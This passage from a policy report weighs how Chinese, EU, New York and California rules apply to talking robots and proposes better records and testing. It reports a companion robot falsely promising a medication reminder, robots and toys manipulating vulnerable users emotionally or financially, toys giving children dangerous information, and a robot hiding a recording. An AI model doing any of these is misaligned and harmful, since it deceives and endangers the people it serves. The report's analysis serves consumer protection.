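3. She relied on the robot and missed the tablet. Her pill box, and evidence that she had rarely missed one before, would help.
4. The missed tablet caused the seizure. She needs a doctor's opinion, and perhaps a blood test from the hospital.
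5. The seizure caused the fall. A neighbour or the ambulance crew may be able to say what they found.

Her lawyer can gather the medical evidence as in any other injury case, but the evidence about the conversation is on computers that the companies control. Unlike Moffatt, she could not take a screenshot, because the promise was spoken. Asking the robot again proves little, because the model may answer differently or the supplier may have changed it. She can testify about what she heard, but the company's lawyer will question her memory, since she wanted a reminder because she forgets things.

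A transcript is better evidence than her memory, but it can mislead. It contains what the speech recognition software detected, so only a recording would reveal that the software got the time wrong. It may also contain a sentence the robot generated but never played aloud. The transcript may help the company, for example if it contains a clear warning to use an alarm clock instead.

The duty to disclose evidence is of little use if the company has already deleted it. If the maker of this robot kept only transcripts, and only for 90 days, as Curio says it does, a woman who spent three months in hospital and rehabilitation before seeing a lawyer could find that no record was left. The tribunal in *Moffatt* drew its conclusion against Air Canada because the airline did not sufficiently explain why evidence was missing, but a company that deletes conversations to protect its users' privacy has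 quite a good explanation.

A robot could save only its promises to do something, along with the recording of the request, the time, the software version and the result of any function it ran. It must create this record whenever it makes a promise, even if it stores no task. This would be better than keeping every conversation for years, which would store far more about the user than a court is ever likely to need. The user should be able to read these records and give them to someone they trust. A Chinese draft proposes an identifier for each robot, which would help show which machine was involved but not what it said.

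Until robots keep such records, her family should write down what she remembers as soon as they can, avoid changing the robot's software or settings, and send every company involved a written request to preserve its data. In the EU, she can also demand a copy of her personal data from a company without first going to court, and that data may include the transcript.

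## Which rules apply to conversational robots?

Liability law compensates people after a robot has harmed them, while other rules try to prevent the harm. In an early attempt at such rules, experts invited by two UK research councils drafted five principles for robot designers at a workshop in 2010. The fourth is that designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's "machine nature should be made transparent". The fifth is that people should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. The drafters suggested a register like the one for cars.

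These principles are only advice, and no regulator can fine a company for ignoring them. Lawmakers have since written binding rules for machines, toys and chatbots, but few specifically for talking robots. Three hypothetical robots, all using a language model, help show what the rules cover. A tabletop companion in the home of a 78-year-old woman remembers what she tells it and asks how she is feeling. A teddy bear talks with children aged three and over. A wheeled humanoid answers guests' questions at a hotel reception desk.

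### China's plan for humanoids

China's industry ministry announced a plan on 2 December 2026 for a mandatory national standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, list its main requirements:

- The robot must keep telling people that it is a robot for as long as it is switched on.
- It must limit "excessive" emotional companionship and must not lead users into emotional dependence. Users must be able to turn off its emotional mode with one touch.
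- The user must actively confirm any intimate physical contact beforehand.
- The robot needs informed consent to handle data, and must protect people automatically in private settings. It must encrypt biometric data and delete stored data within set periods. When someone scraps the robot, its data must be destroyed irreversibly.
- Each robot must have a unique identifier that nobody can alter.

According to Stan (2026) in *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions*, the identifier is meant to let investigators trace an incident to whoever is responsible. The fifth British principle has the same purpose. The ministry is planning eight other mandatory standards, including one on data recording.

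None of this is binding yet. The ministry is taking comments from 3 to 9 December on the plan to write the standard, not on a finished text. AiSeek's *China’s humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (2026), a news summary, gives each of the nine standards an 18-month drafting cycle, which would put the final wording in mid-2028.

The drafters will have to decide how much companionship is excessive. Counting conversations would not settle this, since heavy use does not by itself show dependence. The one-touch switch lets each user decide instead, but the people most dependent on a robot may be the least willing to press it. A relative could also press it without asking the user, who would find the robot suddenly cold toward her.

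The robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft the standard. They know what is technically possible, but they would also gain from a loose definition of dependence. In June 2026 UBTech unveiled the U1, a line of lifelike humanoids. It sells them for "emotional companionship" but insists that they are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that UBTech had more than 13,000 pre-orders for the U1 by early July, over ten times the number of full-size humanoids it sold in all of 2025.

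The standard would apply only to humanoids. A separate ministry draft defines humanoids as AI-driven devices that have human-like forms and abilities and can perform complex tasks by themselves, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The hotel robot probably fits this definition, but the tabletop companion and the bear do not, although people can become just as attached to them.

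In April 2026, China issued separate interim measures for AI services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The measures took effect on 15 July and could apply to conversations with the tabletop companion and the bear. A December 2025 draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user spoke of suicide.

### The European Union

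The EU has no law specifically for social robots. Its AI Act covers the software, and several product laws cover the machine.

| Rule | Applies from | Relevance to talking robots |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act: ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 | Bans techniques that distort people's decisions and cause significant harm |
| AI Act: disclosure | 2 August 2026 | People must learn that they are dealing with AI |
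| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Covers physical hazards and stress from working with a machine |
| AI Act: duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 | Requires risk management, records and human oversight |
| Toy Safety Regulation | 1 August 2030 | Covers children's mental health as well as their physical safety |

The disclosure must come no later than the first interaction, and the company need not repeat it. It can omit the disclosure if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that she was dealing with AI. When a system is meant for vulnerable people, providers should take account of age and disability, because a three-year-old may not recognize AI as easily as a hotel guest would. A hotel or care home must also tell people if its robot reads their emotions from their faces or voices. This duty protects visitors as well as the robot's owner.

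The ban on manipulation also covers AI that exploits people's age or disability, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. A robot bear that looks frightened when a child wants to leave may exploit her age, but the threshold is high, because a regulator would also have to show that the bear distorted her behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Ten extra minutes of play would probably not count as significant harm, but an isolated man's loss of his savings might well, if a companion robot persuaded him to hand them over.

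Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. From then, the duties will apply to the bear only if product law requires an outside body to assess it.

The Machinery Regulation requires makers to reduce psychological stress from interaction with a machine, and requires certain autonomous machines to respond to people appropriately through words, gestures or facial expressions. It probably covers the hotel robot. The tabletop companion may instead count as household or radio equipment, which has its own safety rules.

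The new toy regulation requires that toys not endanger children's mental health or cognitive development, but it will not apply for nearly four years. Until then, toys remain under a 2009 directive that deals mainly with physical, chemical and electrical hazards. The EU's general product safety rules fill part of the gap by letting authorities consider mental health risks from connected products. National authorities do most of the enforcement under all these laws.

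### New York and California

The two American states with the most detailed rules have five relevant laws between them.

| Law | In force | Main duty | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: AI companions | Since 5 November 2025 | Tell users they are not communicating with a human; respond to signs of suicide or self-harm | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day |
| California: SB 243 on companion chatbots | Since 1 January 2026 | Disclose AI where people would be misled; have a suicide protocol; protect known minors | Lawsuits by injured people |
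| New York: unsafe features for minors | From 1 January 2027 | Keep 12 kinds of feature from under-18s | Attorney general; up to $25,000 per violation |
| California: SB 867 on toys | 1 January 2027 to 1 January 2031 | Do not make or sell toys with companion chatbots | Lawsuits by injured people |
| New York: chatbot toys | From 22 February 2027, for five years | Do not make or sell chatbot toys | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day per violation |

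Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's toy ban on 24 November 2026. Her office described it as covering toys "with embedded or integrated AI chatbots", according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026). The bill's wording is narrower. In New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a chatbot toy is a children's toy that contains an "AI companion". Under New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion simulates a sustained human-like relationship by doing three things:

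1. It keeps information from earlier conversations to personalise later ones.
2. It asks questions about emotions without being prompted.
3. It sustains a dialogue about personal matters.

A system must do all three to be covered. A bear that forgets each conversation or never asks about feelings unprompted could still tell a child how to light a match, but its maker might argue that it is legal.

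California's ban should be harder to avoid. According to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026), it covers toys whose AI gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The AI does not have to ask unprompted questions about emotions for the ban to apply. The law also covers any product "designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16, so a seller could not avoid it by giving 16 as the age for a toy marketed to three-year-olds. New York uses a federal definition that covers toys for children aged 12 or younger.

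New York's law is easier to enforce than California's because the attorney general does not have to prove that a toy injured anyone. In California, an injured person has to sue, and can recover actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 867 (Padilla)* (2026). Few parents will sue over a disturbing conversation if they cannot show that it injured their child. New York's law forbids anyone to sell a chatbot toy, but it authorises the attorney general to act only against an "operator", meaning a business that operates or provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop could argue that it is not an operator. Amazon, however, has said it will restrict sales where AI toys are illegal.

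Both bans stop sales but don't remove toys that children already have, so the states' chatbot laws still matter for a bear bought in 2025.

### Telling people, and telling children more

The two states differ on when a companion must disclose that it is not human. New York requires a spoken or written notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and another every three hours if the interaction continues, as Counsel Stack's *Notifications* (2026) shows. California requires a notice only if a reasonable person would otherwise think she was talking to a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law does not explain how to apply this test and suggests that companies might disclose anyway.

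Hardly anyone would mistake a tabletop companion such as a talking lamp for a person, so its maker can probably omit the notice in California. New York requires the notice anyway. If the maker knows that the user is a minor, California does require it to tell her that she is dealing with AI, remind her every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

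New York's law on unsafe features for minors, which Hochul signed in October 2026, limits what a machine may say about itself. Companies must block harmful features such as pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). The Senate's version, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), covers almost any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation in speech or writing. When the user is a minor, the system may not suggest that it is alive or has human emotions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about feelings. It also may not use personal information that the minor gave it more than 12 hours earlier.

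Under these rules, a talking toy bear could not tell a child "I missed you". The bill also treats a machine's "non-sentient nature" as a fact, although philosophers have not settled the question. Lawmakers could have avoided taking a side by forbidding claims of feeling that a company has no good evidence for.

The bill affects adults too, because a company may offer these features only after checking that the user is not a minor. Before the tabletop companion could ask a 78-year-old woman, unprompted, whether she felt lonely, its maker would have to confirm that she was an adult, and could not rely on her word alone. The check might take only a moment when she sets up the robot. The company must offer at least one method that either requires no government ID or keeps her anonymous.

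The Business Council, which represents New York employers, objects in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that the bill is too broad and would cover educational tools. For example, it would be helpful for a storytelling robot like ELLA to remember that a child was afraid of dogs last week, but that may count as using personal information after the 12-hour limit. Lawmakers could have banned toys from using such memories to keep a child playing, but let teachers approve their use in lessons.

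### The three robots compared

| Rule | Tabletop companion | Talking bear | Hotel robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's planned humanoid standard | No | No | Probably |
| EU disclosure | Yes, unless obvious to its users | Probably, given its users' age | Yes, unless obvious to guests |
| New York's companion notices | Yes | Yes, if it meets the three-part definition | No, if used solely for customer service |
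| California's companion notices | Only if people would take it for a human | Yes, if the company knows the user is a minor | No, if used only for customer service |
| New York's rules on features for minors | The maker must check the user's age | Yes | No, if it cannot discuss anything else |
| State toy bans | No | Yes in California; in New York, if it meets the three-part definition | No |

The hotel robot's exemptions depend on how freely it can talk. If it chats with a guest about his divorce, the hotel can't easily claim that it is used only for customer service. New York's rules on minors are especially strict, exempting the robot only if it is *unable* to respond on other subjects. Instructing it to stay on topic may not be enough, because language models sometimes fail to follow their instructions.

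### Harms that the rules miss

The tabletop companion could comply with New York's companion law and still falsely promise to remind its owner to take a tablet. It tells her that it is not human, and it refers her to a crisis line if she mentions suicide, as Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires. Neither state's chatbot laws specifically require a company to check that a promised function exists. The robot would also pass an ordinary test of physical safety, because it has not struck her or caught fire. She may have a claim for compensation, but only after she has missed the tablet.

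Gestures are another gap in the rules. A robot that averts its eyes while a second camera records has not made a false statement that would break a chatbot rule, and moving its eyes is not a physical hazard. New York's rules for minors cover "outputs", which might include a frightened face as well as words, but no court has decided whether they do.

New York requires a notice that users are not communicating with a human. If a companion robot also lets a remote operator speak through it, as NEO does, the notice becomes false whenever the operator speaks. The American rules also centre on the user, so a friend visiting the robot's owner may hear no notice.

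Technical standards could fill some of these gaps. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including measures against collisions and other physical hazards. It does little to address whether what a robot says is true, and it excludes toys. IEEE 7001, a 2021 transparency standard, sets measurable levels for what an autonomous system should reveal to groups such as users, bystanders and accident investigators. At one of the higher levels, an owner could ask a robot why it had just done something. If a language model generates the explanation, that explanation also has to be checked against the robot's records. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a care home could include them in its purchasing contract now.

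### Bans, disclosure or testing before sale

Supporters of a ban argue that children should not be the ones to reveal a toy's faults. Children Now's *SB 867* (2026), a fact sheet from the bill's sponsor, cites the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had become attached to a chatbot. He used an app, not a toy, so his case does not show how a talking toy affects a small child. But a ban would spare parents from judging software they cannot inspect. California state senator Steve Padilla presents his bill as a pause while the state writes safety standards. The Assembly passed it 74 to 1, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*.

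Opponents reply that a ban applies equally to careful and careless makers. Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) argues that the ban denies children potentially useful technology and discourages companies from investing in it or working together on safety. The Dispute Index's *AI chatbot toy ban* (2026) reports that the American Toy Association also opposes moratoriums and prefers further study. These objections would be stronger with good evidence that the toys help children. Without such evidence, children lose little by waiting four years for them.

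The case is different for adults. A ban on companion robots would deprive a 78-year-old woman of something she has chosen and may enjoy every day, and no comparable law makes that choice for her. Disclosure leaves the decision to her, costs little and can begin immediately. Besides stating that the robot is a machine, it can cover who operates the robot, when it records and which tasks it cannot perform. But disclosure does not make a faulty product safe. A bear that announces every three hours that it is AI can still tell a child where the knives are, and the experiments on reminders give little reason to expect the announcement to weaken a strong attachment.

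Testing before sale addresses the fault itself. The Sharkeys and the groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay in November have called for it. A testing rule would reward makers that built better guardrails and keep good products on sale. It would also move the cost of finding faults from consumer groups to the companies that profit from the products.

The main difficulty is the lack of an agreed test. A few hundred conversations without a failure cannot rule out rare ones, and a new language model could invalidate an earlier certificate. Small companies might be unable to afford repeated tests. A regulator could begin with faults that are easy to test for, by requiring evidence that every promised function works, that a child can leave without the toy pleading, and that the filters hold in long conversations. It could also require companies to repeat the tests after each major update and report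 serious failures after sale. This would not prove that a robot was safe, but it would have caught some of the failures that PIRG found in Kumma and Miko.

Testing seems the best long-term rule for robots sold to children and to adults who cannot protect themselves, with disclosure for everyone. A temporary ban on toys is reasonable while no test exists, but only if someone uses that time to develop one. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* describes a task force of state agencies that would study the risks during the ban, but the Senate's bill text does not create one. Unless the agencies start that work anyway, the same toys could return to shops without a test to pass when New York's ban expires in 2032.
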